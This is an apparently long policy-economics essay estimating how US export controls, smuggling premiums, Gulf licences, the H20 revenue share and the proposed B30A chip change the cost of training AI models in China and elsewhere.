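Court cases provide better evidence of quantities than of prices. American prosecutors accused several employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware. These are allegations, and the indictment explicitly states only that $510 million worth reached China. Epoch AI's table lists the $2.5 billion as a manufacturer's value, so it doesn't show what the final buyers paid. Only three of the table's twelve diversion cases include a resale price, and all three prices come from journalists' interviews.

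At 50,000 dollars a chip, the hourly cost of an owned H100 rises from 1.36 dollars to about 2.05, and the example run costs 82 million dollars instead of 55 million. That is 1.5 times as much, compared with about 4 times for the legal H20. Delivery took weeks, less time than many licence applications took.

### The premium in 2026

The premium grew after enforcement tightened. Several outlets have tracked the price of a server holding eight B300 chips, the top of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra line. The Standard carries a Reuters report from April, and Thubron's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* relays a Financial Times report from June. 财经杂志's *倒卖B300* (2026), from the Chinese business magazine Caijing, covers the autumn. Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China's Grey Market* (2026) relays reporting by the South China Morning Post. The dollar figures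 for China assume 7 yuan to the dollar.

| Date | Price in China | Price in the US | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan ($0.6 million) | $500,000 | 1.1 | The Standard |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan ($1.0 million) | $550,000 | 1.8 | The Standard |
| June 2026 | over 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | $400,000 | 2.8 | Thubron |
| September 2026 | over 15 million yuan ($2.1 million) | $550,000 | 3.9 | 财经杂志 |
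| 10 October 2026 | over 17 million yuan ($2.4 million) | $550,000 | 4.4 | 财经杂志 |
| Early December 2026 | 22 million yuan ($3.1 million) | $770,000 to $1.2 million | 2.6 to 4.1 | Freedom Bunker |

The ratio falls in the last row only because its American price comes from third-party listings, which are far above the factory price. Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, citing Washington Post reporting from Shenzhen, compares quotes of $3 million to $3.4 million there with $500,000 to $600,000 in the United States, a ratio of five to six. The right American price depends on whether the buyer can order from the manufacturer.

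All the late figures are asking prices. The Caijing report follows a broker who spent two months looking for B300s without closing a deal. One night he waited outside a hotel where a server owner was supposedly staying and found forty or fifty people there, all brokers like himself. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China* reports a warning from people in the trade that many sellers may be middlemen or scammers. Actual sale prices may therefore be lower, but the rise since late 2025 is too large and appears in too many places for brokers to have invented it.

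Reuters' sources attributed the rise to strong demand from Chinese technology companies and to the US prosecution of Supermicro's co-founder in March, which frightened suppliers. BIS's remote access rule of November 2026 then pushed some buyers who had rented abroad back towards smuggled machines.

At 3 million dollars a server, each B300 costs 375,000 dollars. With the earlier assumptions about network, capital and a four-year life, and 2 kilowatts of power per chip, an hour of use costs about 13.50 dollars per chip. That is 4.4 times the cost for a buyer who pays 550,000 dollars for the server, which is about 3.05 dollars, so smuggled chips are no longer the bargain they were in 2024.

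### Cheaper to rent in China

In September 2024, the Financial Times reported rental prices that seemed to contradict these premiums. Four small Chinese cloud companies were renting out servers with eight A100s for about 6 dollars an hour, or 75 cents per chip, while similar services in the United States charged about 10 dollars, or 1.25 dollars per chip. The newspaper took the low price as a sign of widespread smuggling and a strong resale market.

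Renting from large providers was no cheaper in China than abroad. Alibaba and ByteDance, which avoided smuggled chips, charged two to four times as much as the small firms. After discounts, their prices were in line with the 15 to 32 dollars that Amazon's cloud service charged.

Idle capacity is the best-supported explanation for the low rents. Local governments and companies with no experience of data centres had bought chips in 2023, expecting to profit from them. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that China's AI computing centres offered 1.7 billion chip-hours in the first half of 2024 and that customers used 560 million of them, about a third. Eight A100s with their server and cooling use perhaps 70 cents of electricity an hour, so an owner was better off renting them out for 6 dollars an hour than leaving them idle. However, the chip-hour estimate also covers Chinese-made chips, which were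 harder to use and probably stood idle more often than Nvidia's.

Demand had also dropped. Dozens of companies trained their own language models in 2023, but many had given up a year later. By one count, which ChinaTalk warns has no source, only about 10% of the 188 models that Chinese regulators had approved by October 2024 were still in training. Chinese cloud companies expected demand to recover around the middle of 2025, and later prices support that forecast. James (2026) reports in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* that the price of A100 servers had tripled by June 2026, to as much as $82,000.

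Chinese companies could freely buy the A100 from its release in 2020 until October 2022, so a cheap A100 for rent was not necessarily smuggled. Owners who had bought at the old price could also undercut anyone who paid a premium later. The same thing happened with newer chips in 2026. In April, a B300 server rented for up to 190,000 yuan a month. At that rate, a buyer who had paid 4 million yuan a few months earlier would recover the purchase price in 21 months, while one who paid the April price of 7 million would need 37. Rents follow what owners paid in the past and lag behind the current price of chips. The A100's age cannot fully explain its low rent, because the chip was two years older when its price tripled.

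There is little evidence that subsidies explain the price gap. Local authorities invited bids for at least 30 AI computing centres between January and October 2024, worth 27.5 billion yuan or more, and a public owner may accept rents too low to recover construction costs. Some localities also offered cheap electricity. But even free electricity would have accounted for less than one dollar of the small clouds' four-dollar gap, and ChinaTalk describes no payments towards rents.

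### From eight chips to thousands

Taken at face value, the rent of 75 cents an hour makes large runs in China look affordable. An A100 peaks at 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so at 35% of peak the example run needs 127 million chip-hours. That costs 95 million dollars at the Chinese rent, not much more than the 80 million for H100s at 2 dollars an hour.

Nobody could have bought the run at that price, because finishing it in 84 days would have taken 63,000 A100s in one place, or about 7,900 of the servers that the small clouds were renting out. One such server would have needed 1,800 years. If all the chips in Chinese data centres had been A100s, their idle hours in the first half of 2024 would have come to nine times what the run needed, but the chips were spread across the country.

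An Alibaba Cloud researcher sorted China's supposed clusters of 10,000 chips by whether they worked as one machine. Some existed as single clusters only on paper, with a few hundred or a few thousand chips in each of several cities. Others had their chips in one building but used them for separate models. Only the rest could train a single model on all their chips, which takes a fast network and software like DeepSeek's. The rental price of an eight-chip server includes neither. Without them, chips reach a smaller share of their peak speed, and if that share is 20% instead of 35%, the cost rises from 95 million dollars to 167 million.

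Order size also affects the price of both renting and buying chips. Renting eight chips has little effect on the market, but renting 63,000 would use up the surplus that made them cheap. One vendor told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. The 2,400-chip order cost 50,000 dollars a chip, well above the price of a single H100 on a market stall.

The low rental price is a better guide to the cost of smaller runs. A run the size of DeepSeek-V3, at 2.9×10^24 operations, needs about 7.4 million A100-hours, which would cost 5.5 million dollars at 75 cents an hour. It would take five months on 2,048 chips. A single Chinese data centre could have held that many, and a developer fine-tuning an existing model needs far fewer. Developers doing either kind of work benefited from the glut of 2024. By December 2026 the glut had ended. A Shenzhen reseller told the South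 China Morning Post that B300 servers had long been out of stock, both to buy and to rent.

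## 2025: country caps and the Gulf licences

Smuggled chips often reach China through third countries. BIS responded in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, by extending its licence requirement to the whole world. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, took effect on 13 January, but companies had until 15 May to comply. Two days before that deadline, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, and the US government then negotiated chip sales with the Gulf states one at a time.

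### Quotas for most of the world

BIS sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, could keep buying without limit. China, Russia, Macau and the other arms-embargoed destinations still faced a presumption of denial. Nearly all other countries, including India, Israel, Switzerland, Malaysia, Brazil and the Gulf states, got a quota.

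The rule (BIS 2025) set each country's quota at 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, for the three years from 2025 to 2027. Officials would presume approval until a country reached its quota and then refuse further applications. A government could double its quota by giving Washington certain assurances, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

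Small orders needed no licence and did not count towards the quota. Each buyer could import 26.9 million TPP a year this way, or about 1,700 H100s. BIS treated a parent company and its subsidiaries as one buyer.

Data centre operators could also apply for their own allowances outside the quota. A company approved for a single country, which BIS called a national operator, had a ceiling that rose in steps from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to 5.06 billion in 2027. A company from the United States or one of the 18 allies could become a universal operator and build almost anywhere, but it had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in the United States and the allied countries, and no more than 7% in any other single country. American operators also had to keep half of their AI computing power in the United States.

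| Allowance | Limit (TPP) | In H100s | Example run on all the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small order, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 2.7 years |
| Country quota, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 | 33 days |
| Country quota with assurances | 1.58 billion | 100,000 | 17 days |
| National operator, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 | 17 days |
| National operator, end of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 | 6 days |
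| National operator, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 | 5 days |

The run times assume all the chips are in one cluster, which is unlikely for a country quota. If 50 companies each bought 1,000 chips, each would need 4.6 years for the example run. A buyer relying on small orders could finish the run somewhat sooner than the table shows by ordering again every year. With 1,700 more chips arriving each January, it would take about 22 months.

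Newer chips use up the quota faster. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, converts the 50,000 H100s into about 22,000 B200s or 13,200 GB300s, the version of the B300 that Nvidia sells in its largest systems. CSIS treats the falling numbers as a tightening of the cap, but training capacity falls by less than the number of chips because each new chip does more work. The conversion implies that a GB300 has 3.8 times the TPP of an H100, apparently because the formula counts its speed on 4-bit numbers. On the 16-bit numbers common in training, it is only about 2.5 times as fast. A country that used its whole quota on GB300s would therefore need about 50 days for the example run instead of 33. A cap measured in TPP gives buyers a reason to choose the chip that does the most training per unit of quota, even if another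 does more per dollar.

The bigger problem for a capped country was that training runs elsewhere were growing while its quota was fixed until the end of 2027. McGuire estimates that the largest runs grow by a factor of 4.2 each year. At that rate, they would grow about 74-fold in three years.

Approved operators also needed permission from BIS to train a closed model using more than 10^26 operations in a capped country, or for a company from one. That threshold was twice the size of the example run and would rise as freely published models improved. CSIS concluded that the aim was to keep capped countries at least a generation behind the leading models.

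### What a binding cap does to the price of a run

A cap binds when buyers want more chips at the normal price than the cap allows. Local chip rents then rise until demand falls to the available supply. Suppose an H100 rents for 2 dollars an hour abroad and the cap pushes the local rent to 3 dollars. A developer who rents locally pays 120 million dollars for the example run instead of 80 million, a cost multiple of 1.5.

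The chip costs its owner no more than before, so the extra dollar an hour is profit, which economists call scarcity value. Over four years of continuous use, this profit comes to about 35,000 dollars a chip, nearly as much as the 36,900 dollars the chip cost with its server and network. For a full quota of 50,000 H100s, it would be about 1.75 billion dollars.

Under the AI Diffusion Rule, the buyers whose applications reached BIS first would have received the allowance and, with it, the chips' scarcity value, though Nvidia could have taken some of the gain by raising its prices. CSIS expected governments to steer the chips to national projects. A favoured laboratory would then have paid 36,900 dollars for a machine worth about twice as much, while the country's other developers paid the higher rent.

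A developer that trains on its own permitted chips also bears the cost. It spends as much on hardware as an unrestricted developer, but it gives up the 120 million dollars it could have earned by renting out the same chip-hours.

Remote access would have limited how far local rents could rise. A developer in Malaysia could still have rented chips in Japan for a run below the threshold, so few customers would have paid much more at home unless they needed to keep their data there. Universal operators could also have brought in their own chips. An American cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s could have put 70,000 of them in one country, more than the country's whole quota. CSIS predicted that owners of new data centres, with loans to repay, would lease their buildings to such companies instead of waiting for their own approval. Much of the scarcity value would then have gone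 to American cloud companies.

Neither route was open for a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer from a capped country needed BIS's permission to buy that training run, even from an approved operator.

### The case for the rule and the case against it

BIS justified the rule by saying that advanced models could help people build weapons of mass destruction, mount cyberattacks and carry out mass surveillance. It argued that vetted companies working under secure conditions could still spread the models' benefits.

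Several supporters of tighter control made the practical case for it in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast about the new rule. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle, Google and other cloud companies. He also said Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data centre capacity, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Most of this capacity was planned but not yet built. CSIS, using SemiAnalysis data, put Malaysia's capacity at 100 megawatts in 2023 and projected about 3.5 gigawatts by 2027.

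Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant to the research organisation RAND, argued that BIS had too little enforcement capacity to find diverted chips unless it first knew where all the large data centres were. Lennart Heim of RAND said the rule could reduce paperwork. Microsoft had needed a licence for every shipment to the United Arab Emirates, and a single approval as a universal operator would replace those licences.

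The limits on where companies could build would have changed little for the industry as a whole. CSIS reported that the United States already had more than half of the world's AI data centre capacity, and that it and the allied countries together had more than three-quarters. The limits would have affected some companies more. Oracle planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which CSIS thought would take it over the 7% limit. Oracle's executive vice president, Ken Glueck, attacked the rule in a series of blog posts. The National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025) reported that many others in the American technology industry warned that the rule would harm American companies.

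Lower sales in capped countries would not necessarily reduce sales overall, because CSIS expected much of the demand to move to the allies, with Australia gaining most. The loss would be permanent only if buyers turned to other suppliers, and CSIS thought they eventually would. It predicted that wealthy capped countries would develop modest chips of their own and build on Chinese open models. It did not expect Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to fill the gap soon, because Huawei's chips were one or two generations behind. CSIS also cited a projection that China would make 1.8 million of them by the end of 2025, compared with 14.3 million AI chips going into American data centres.

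### A rule that nobody had to obey

BIS told its enforcement officials to ignore the rule and promised a replacement, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. No country ever reached a quota, so no quota raised local chip rents, and any increase in a capped chip's value from scarcity remains a prediction.

The four months before the reversal offer little evidence either. CSIS named the projects most at risk, including Oracle's investment in Malaysia, a $4.3 billion partnership there between Nvidia and the conglomerate YTL, a three-gigawatt campus that Reliance Industries planned in India, and a 4.75-gigawatt campus that Scala Data Centers proposed in Brazil. It did not identify any project that its owners had delayed, moved or made smaller because of the rule. Projects of that size take years, and a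 pause of a few months could have many causes.

Buyers also had a reason to buy early, because BIS planned to count only licensed chips towards each quota and most capped countries needed no licence before 15 May. A Malaysian or Indian company that feared the cap could have bought as many chips as it could get before then. A rise in orders would have shown that buyers expected the cap to limit their purchases, but not what training would cost once it did.

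The rule was less of a threat to the Gulf states than to Malaysia because they already needed a licence for any advanced chip. CSIS noted that the small-order exception and the quotas would have given them clearer routes to buy. When BIS dropped the rule, the older licence requirement still applied to them. The worldwide requirement stayed in the regulations, but BIS enforced it only for certain groups of countries, including the Gulf states.

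### The United Arab Emirates

Although licences for most Gulf buyers formally carried a presumption of approval, Washington had blocked large sales because it feared the chips would end up in China, Wilkins reports in *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined*. This changed in May 2025, when the United States and the United Arab Emirates signed an agreement on AI cooperation. Later that year, Washington authorised the Emirates and Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 chips each.

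If those chips were GB300s, each authorisation covered about 2.7 times the computing power allowed by the country quota in the AI Diffusion Rule. With each chip running at 2.5 times the speed of an H100, 35,000 of them would finish the example run in about 19 days.

The Emirates had promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. It makes no sense to count that sum as part of the price of the chips. At $550,000 for a server with eight B300s, 35,000 chips cost about $2.4 billion, so the pledge was nearly 600 times as large. The Emirates also wanted other things from Washington, and may have made some of those investments anyway.

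Getting a licence was still laborious and often delayed, and could take months, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal report. In July 2026, BIS removed the licence requirement for a short list of buyers. Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) credits the Emirates with helping the United States in its war with Iran and with improving their own export controls.

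Emirati government agencies can now buy advanced chips without a licence. American companies on an approved list, including Amazon, Apple and xAI, and their local subsidiaries can too, according to Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*. The only Emirati companies on the list are the AI company G42 and its affiliate Core42, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*. Everyone else in the country still needs a licence.

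G42 and Core42 must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply to keep their status. G42 plans to sell most of its shares to American investors, according to people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the Emirates' national security adviser, controls G42. In January 2025, he and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of a cryptocurrency company started by the Trump family. Democrats in Congress call this a conflict of interest, which the White House denies.

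BIS said it kept an export control officer in the Emirates to watch for diversion. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Wall Street Journal that help against Iran did not prove that the Emirates could keep a data centre secure.

### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Saudi Arabia has no such list. In July 2026, no other Middle Eastern state had the Emirates' new status, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology*, so Saudi purchases still depend on licences. Most of those purchases go through Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. When Humain launched in May 2025, it and Nvidia planned up to 500 megawatts of data centres over five years, enough for several hundred thousand chips, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin's Humain flexes its AI muscle* (2026). The licence for 35,000 chips covered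 only a small part of that plan.

By September 2026, Humain was running a cloud service on Nvidia B300s and had started up systems built on chips from Nvidia's American rival AMD. The National's *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (2026) reports that the partners still plan up to one gigawatt by 2030. In October, Humain added 84 megawatts to its Nvidia plans, 50 of them for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

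Qatar received the largest approval. On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department cleared 300,000 advanced chips, and Wilkins reports that up to 200,000 of them will go to American-owned data centres in Qatar. The rest will go to QAI, the state's AI company.

| Date | Country | What Washington allowed | Who may hold the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | United Arab Emirates | Up to 35,000 chips | Licensed buyers |
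| 2025 | Saudi Arabia | Up to 35,000 chips | Licensed buyers |
| July 2026 | United Arab Emirates | Licence-free purchases, no stated limit | Government agencies, G42, Core42 and listed American companies |
| November 2026 | Qatar | 300,000 chips | Up to 200,000 in American-owned data centres, the rest with QAI |

### What the conditions cost

The conditions attached to a licence raise the hourly cost of a chip in several ways, and most of them are small.

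Security is mainly a fixed cost, so strict conditions favour large operators. The AI Diffusion Rule gives the most detailed list of what American officials wanted from a foreign operator. The list included round-the-clock patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response, server rooms without windows, a yearly outside audit, and a count of all chips twice a year. An operator also had to remove Chinese AI chips and network equipment from its supply chain. If such measures cost 20 million dollars a year at one site, they would add 7 cents an hour to the 1.36 dollars that an owned H100 costs at a site with 35,000 chips, and 46 cents, or a third, at a site with 5,000.

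A six-month delay matters more for the lost time than for the added cost, which depends on what stands idle. If the building stands idle and costs 20,000 dollars per chip, including power and cooling, six months of interest at 10% adds 1,000 dollars per chip, or 3 cents for each hour of the chip's four-year life. If the operator has already bought the chips and they lose six months of that life in a warehouse, the hourly cost rises from 1.36 dollars to about 1.54.

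BIS estimated that its July 2026 rule would save about 50 licence applications a year, worth $950 in paperwork. Industry analysts told the Wall Street Journal that the greater access to chips could be worth billions of dollars.

An investment pledge costs the buyer only the return it gives up. Suppose a fund must invest one dollar in the United States for each dollar it spends on chips, and earns one percentage point a year less there than elsewhere. On a 36,900-dollar chip, the loss over four years is about 1,500 dollars, or 4 cents an hour. The state usually pays this, so a developer renting the chips may never notice it.

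Uncertainty about future licences can raise the cost of borrowing. Humain and a partner, Infra, signed financing deals worth $667 million in November 2026, according to *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (Arab News, 2026). On a loan of that size, each extra percentage point of interest costs up to $6.7 million a year. In the earlier example, a rise from 10% to 13% adds 6 cents an hour.

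The security costs of a large site, a six-month wait with an empty building, the pledge and the more expensive loan together come to 20 cents an hour. They raise the cost of the example run on owned H100s from 55 million dollars to about 62 million, a cost multiple of about 1.15. All these inputs are assumptions, but even if they were three times as high, the multiple would stay below 1.5, compared with about 4 for a Chinese developer using H20s.

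Developers that are not on the list face a different price. An Emirati start-up can ask BIS to approve it, and the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Upgrades the UAE from Country Group D to Country Group A* says that the bureau will review such requests within 30 days, together with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. Until it has approval or its own licence, the start-up has to rent chips, either abroad or from G42, Core42 or one of the American companies. If chips are scarce in the Emirates, the higher rents go to those companies. The American government decides who is on the list and can ask for something in return, as it did when it told G42 and Core42 to become American.

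## 2025: the H20 licence, the revenue share and the B30A proposal

In April 2025 the American government stopped Nvidia from freely selling China the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia had designed to stay under the American limits. In August it offered Nvidia licences in exchange for 15% of the revenue, whereas in the Gulf it asked the buyers for something in return for chips. Chinese regulators then steered companies away from the H20, and Nvidia sold very few under the new licences. The payment would have added little to the cost of training on H20s. Developers lost more through delay and the risk of planning a training run around a chip that either government could block.

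### From April to October

On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send the H20 to China, to the other arms-embargoed countries or to companies headquartered in them. Five days later it added that the requirement would last indefinitely. BIS did this by letter, without first publishing a rule. The letter covered the H20 and any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two, according to Nvidia's (2025) filing with the stock market regulator. The October 2023 rule had set no limit on either kind of bandwidth.

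The government said it was worried that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. TrendForce relayed a report that Tencent had already installed H20s in a facility for training a large AI model, possibly in breach of American rules. The same requirement applied to AMD's MI308, a rival chip for the Chinese market. Buyers had little warning. Data Center Dynamics noted that news reports earlier that week had claimed Washington would not restrict the H20, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a dinner at Donald Trump's Mar-a-Lago club.

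Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on H20s that it had made or committed to buy from suppliers. The charge came to $4.5 billion when Nvidia reported its results in May, and it cut the company's gross margin for the quarter from 71.3% to 61.0%. Those results and the annual report that Nvidia filed in February 2026 give a rough count of the chips involved. The last column assumes the H20's launch price of $12,000 to $15,000 a chip.

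| H20 sales to China | Revenue | Approximate number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Sold between late January and 9 April 2025 | $4.6 billion | 310,000 to 380,000 |
| Blocked between 9 and 27 April | $2.5 billion | 170,000 to 210,000 |
| Expected loss from May to July | $8.0 billion | 530,000 to 670,000 |
| Sold under the licences of August 2025 | $60 million | 4,000 to 5,000 |

The example run needs 134,000 H20s to finish in 84 days, so the chips that Nvidia could not ship in April would have been enough. The 4,000 to 5,000 that it sold under licence would take six to eight years to finish the same run.

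The US government reversed its position in July, and Nvidia said it would restart sales. On 11 August, Trump confirmed that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its H20 revenue from China. AMD would pay the same share on the MI308, according to an unnamed source in Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia, AMD Reach Deal to Give US a Cut of China AI* (2025). By the end of August, several Chinese customers had licences. Yet Nvidia shipped nothing to them that quarter because officials had not published rules for the payment, KRDO reported. Nvidia did sell about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China.

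By then Beijing had begun to discourage purchases. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, asked Nvidia whether anyone could track H20s or switch them off remotely, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia denied that its chips had such weaknesses and attributed the suspicion to American bills that would have required tracking features. By late October, Chinese regulators had banned purchases of the H20 and of another cut-down Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, according to the Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025).

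### How much of the 15% Washington collected

The revenue share probably raised very little. In August, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said the company should be able to ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s if geopolitical issues subsided. The actual figure was about $60 million, according to *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* in Nvidia's annual report, and 15% of that is $9 million. AMD reported about $390 million of MI308 sales to China in the last quarter of 2025, and 15% of that is about $59 million.

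It is unclear whether either company paid. Kress called the 15% a government "expectation" and pointed out that no regulation required it. In its filing for the quarter to April 2026, Nvidia still said that officials expected "15% or more". Three months later, Nvidia no longer mentioned the payment in the matching passage on the H20, and said that Chinese government restrictions had kept it from selling its H20 inventory.

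If sales had gone ahead, the effect on the cost of a training run would have depended on whether Nvidia or its buyers bore the payment. Nvidia would have kept 85 cents of each dollar, so to earn the same amount per chip it would have had to raise its price by 17.6%, or about $2,100 to $2,600. On the earlier assumptions, that increase would have raised the hourly cost of an owned H20 from 78–90 cents to 85–99 cents. The example run would have cost about $230 million to $265 million, and its cost multiple would have risen from about 4 to about 4.5. But Nvidia warned that it might not be able to pass on any of the 15%, in which case buyers would have paid the old price.

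### The legal doubt

The payment may have been illegal, as lawyers pointed out within a day of the announcement. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 bars the government from charging a fee for submitting, processing or considering a licence application. Kendler, a former official now at the law firm Mayer Brown, told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that the legal authority for the payments was "murky" even if they were side deals outside the licensing process.

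The revenue share also raises a constitutional problem, because the Export Clause bars any tax or duty on goods exported from a state. The Supreme Court has applied the clause strictly. In 1998, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration pay-to-play tactics on AI chip sales to China?*, the court struck down a "user fee" on cargo leaving American ports because it looked like a tax. A flat percentage of revenue bears even less relation to the cost of processing a licence.

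The government's best defence is that H20s may never count as exports from an American state, because TSMC makes them in Taiwan and Nvidia can ship them from there. Some court decisions support that reading, but the Supreme Court has not settled the point, according to Dong's *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (2026). Dong, a lawyer at an advocacy group, adds that only Congress can levy taxes, so the payment would be unlawful even if the Export Clause did not apply.

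A lawsuit also needs a willing plaintiff, and Dong lists many possible ones, including rival chip companies and American customers whose orders might arrive late. The Chinese buyers could sue too, but Dong expects that they would rather pay an extra 15% than risk losing access. Tom's Hardware reported in August 2025 that the White House was still working out the legality and mechanics of the deal. This uncertainty was another reason chips might not reach the developers waiting for them. Washington later took its share of H200 sales through a 25% import tariff instead.

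### How uncertainty becomes a cost

Suppose a Chinese developer orders 20,000 H20s, builds a network for all of them, and loses its supply halfway through. The network cost per chip doubles for the 10,000 that arrived, which adds about 17% to the hourly cost on the earlier assumptions, and the run takes twice as long. A developer who knows this could happen will spend money to avoid it.

One precaution is to buy early and hold stock. According to IFP, Huawei stockpiled Korean high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory mounted beside the processor in an AI chip, before Washington restricted sales to China in December 2024. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance also increased their H20 orders in the months before April 2025. This is weaker evidence of stockpiling, because Nellis, reporting for Reuters, attributes the increase to demand for DeepSeek's models. As in the Gulf example, six months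 in a warehouse adds about 13% to a chip's hourly cost, more than the 15% payment would have added even if Nvidia had passed on all of it.

Whoever pays in advance bears the risk of a cut-off, as Nvidia's documented loss on the H20 shows. Nvidia orders components long before it sells the chips, sometimes on terms it cannot cancel, and says it has paid deposits and premiums to secure supply. When the licence requirement arrived, it owed money for components of a chip with few other buyers, so it has good reason to ask customers to pay first. For a buyer, paying six months early at 10% interest adds 5% to the price of a chip, or about 2 cents an hour on an H20, but the larger danger is losing the deposit.

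A developer can also keep its software running on a second kind of chip. Nvidia reports that export controls have already led some customers outside China to design American chips out of their products, to reduce the compliance burden and the risk. Nvidia lobbies against the controls, so it has an interest in saying this, but its revenue depends on knowing what customers do. The cost of supporting a second chip is mostly fixed. If it took 50 engineers a year at $200,000 each, the $10 million would add 4% or 5% to the cost of the example run on H20s, and 60% to 70% to that of a run the size of DeepSeek-V3, which costs $14 million to $17 million on the same chips. Some American laboratories train on several kinds of chip by choice, so not all of this cost comes from licensing.

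The remaining option is to wait, as AMD's customers had to. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said that the MI308s sold in the last quarter of 2025 had been on order since very early that year, according to Gairola (2026). At the rate McGuire estimates, the largest training runs grow nearly threefold in nine months. AMD also forecast only $100 million of Chinese sales for the following quarter and none beyond that, because it could not predict which licences it would get. A company that cannot forecast sales is unlikely to reserve factory capacity for them, so the next buyer may wait even longer.

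### The B30A

On the day he confirmed the 15% payment, Trump also said he might let China have a version of Blackwell, Nvidia's best generation of chips, weakened by 30% to 50%. Nvidia was planning such a chip, the B30A. The B300 has two processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, and eight stacks of HBM. The B30A would reportedly have one die and four stacks, giving it half the performance at about half the price.

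IFP, which opposed the sale, calculated that the B30A would have more than 12 times the H20's total processing performance. In 16-bit arithmetic it would be about eight times as fast, still a far larger improvement than any earlier chip for China had offered.

The extra cost of using a half-speed, half-price chip comes from the equipment around it. IFP compared the cost of a cluster of B30As with that of a cluster of B300s with the same total speed and memory bandwidth.

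1. **Servers.** IFP took a B300 to cost $53,000 and a B30A $22,500. No prices existed for B30A servers, so it looked at an older pair of chips. A server with eight H200s costs about 10 times as much as one H200, while a server with eight H20s costs about 13 times as much as one H20, because the rest of the machine costs nearly the same in both. Those ratios give $530,000 for a B300 server and $293,000 for a B30A server. Two B30A servers therefore cost 1.1 times as much as one B300 server.
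2. **Network.** Twice as many chips need about twice as much equipment to connect them, so this part costs 2 times as much.
3. **Energy.** An H200 server draws 2.4 times as much power as an H20 server. If the same holds for the newer pair, two B30A servers use 0.8 times the power of one B300 server.
4. **Weights.** Epoch AI's data on 41 clusters for training leading models put servers at 71% of the cost, networking at 19% and energy at 10%.

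| Part of the cost | Share in a B300 cluster | B30A cost relative to B300 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 71% | 1.1 | 0.78 |
| Network | 19% | 2.0 | 0.38 |
| Energy | 10% | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Total | 100% | | 1.24 |

The example run would cost about $49 million on owned B300s, with servers at $550,000 each, and about $61 million on B30As. The cost multiple is therefore about 1.2, and most of the increase comes from the network. The B30A run would cost roughly a quarter as much as the same run on H20s.

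The result changes little with different weights. For example, the shares in the earlier example of an owned H100 give 1.23. American buyers paid $500,000 to $550,000 for a B300 server. If everything except the chips cost the same in a B30A server, those prices imply a ratio of 1.02 to 1.11, so IFP's server estimate of 1.1 also looks reasonable, though it is at the upper end.

Other inputs affect the multiple more. The assumed price of $22,500 is 42% of the B300's. The multiple would be about 1.33 if the price were exactly half, or if Nvidia had passed on a 15% payment to Washington in full. A larger cluster may also need an extra layer of switches. If that made the network 2.5 times as expensive, instead of twice as expensive, the multiple would be 1.34.

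The result is most sensitive to the share of peak speed that each cluster achieves. IFP assumed that this share would be the same for both clusters, since the two chips have the same balance between arithmetic and memory speed. But a B30A cluster has twice as many chips exchanging results. If it reached 30% of its peak while the B300 cluster reached 35%, the multiple would be 1.45. Even then, a Chinese developer would pay far less to train on B30As than on H20s.

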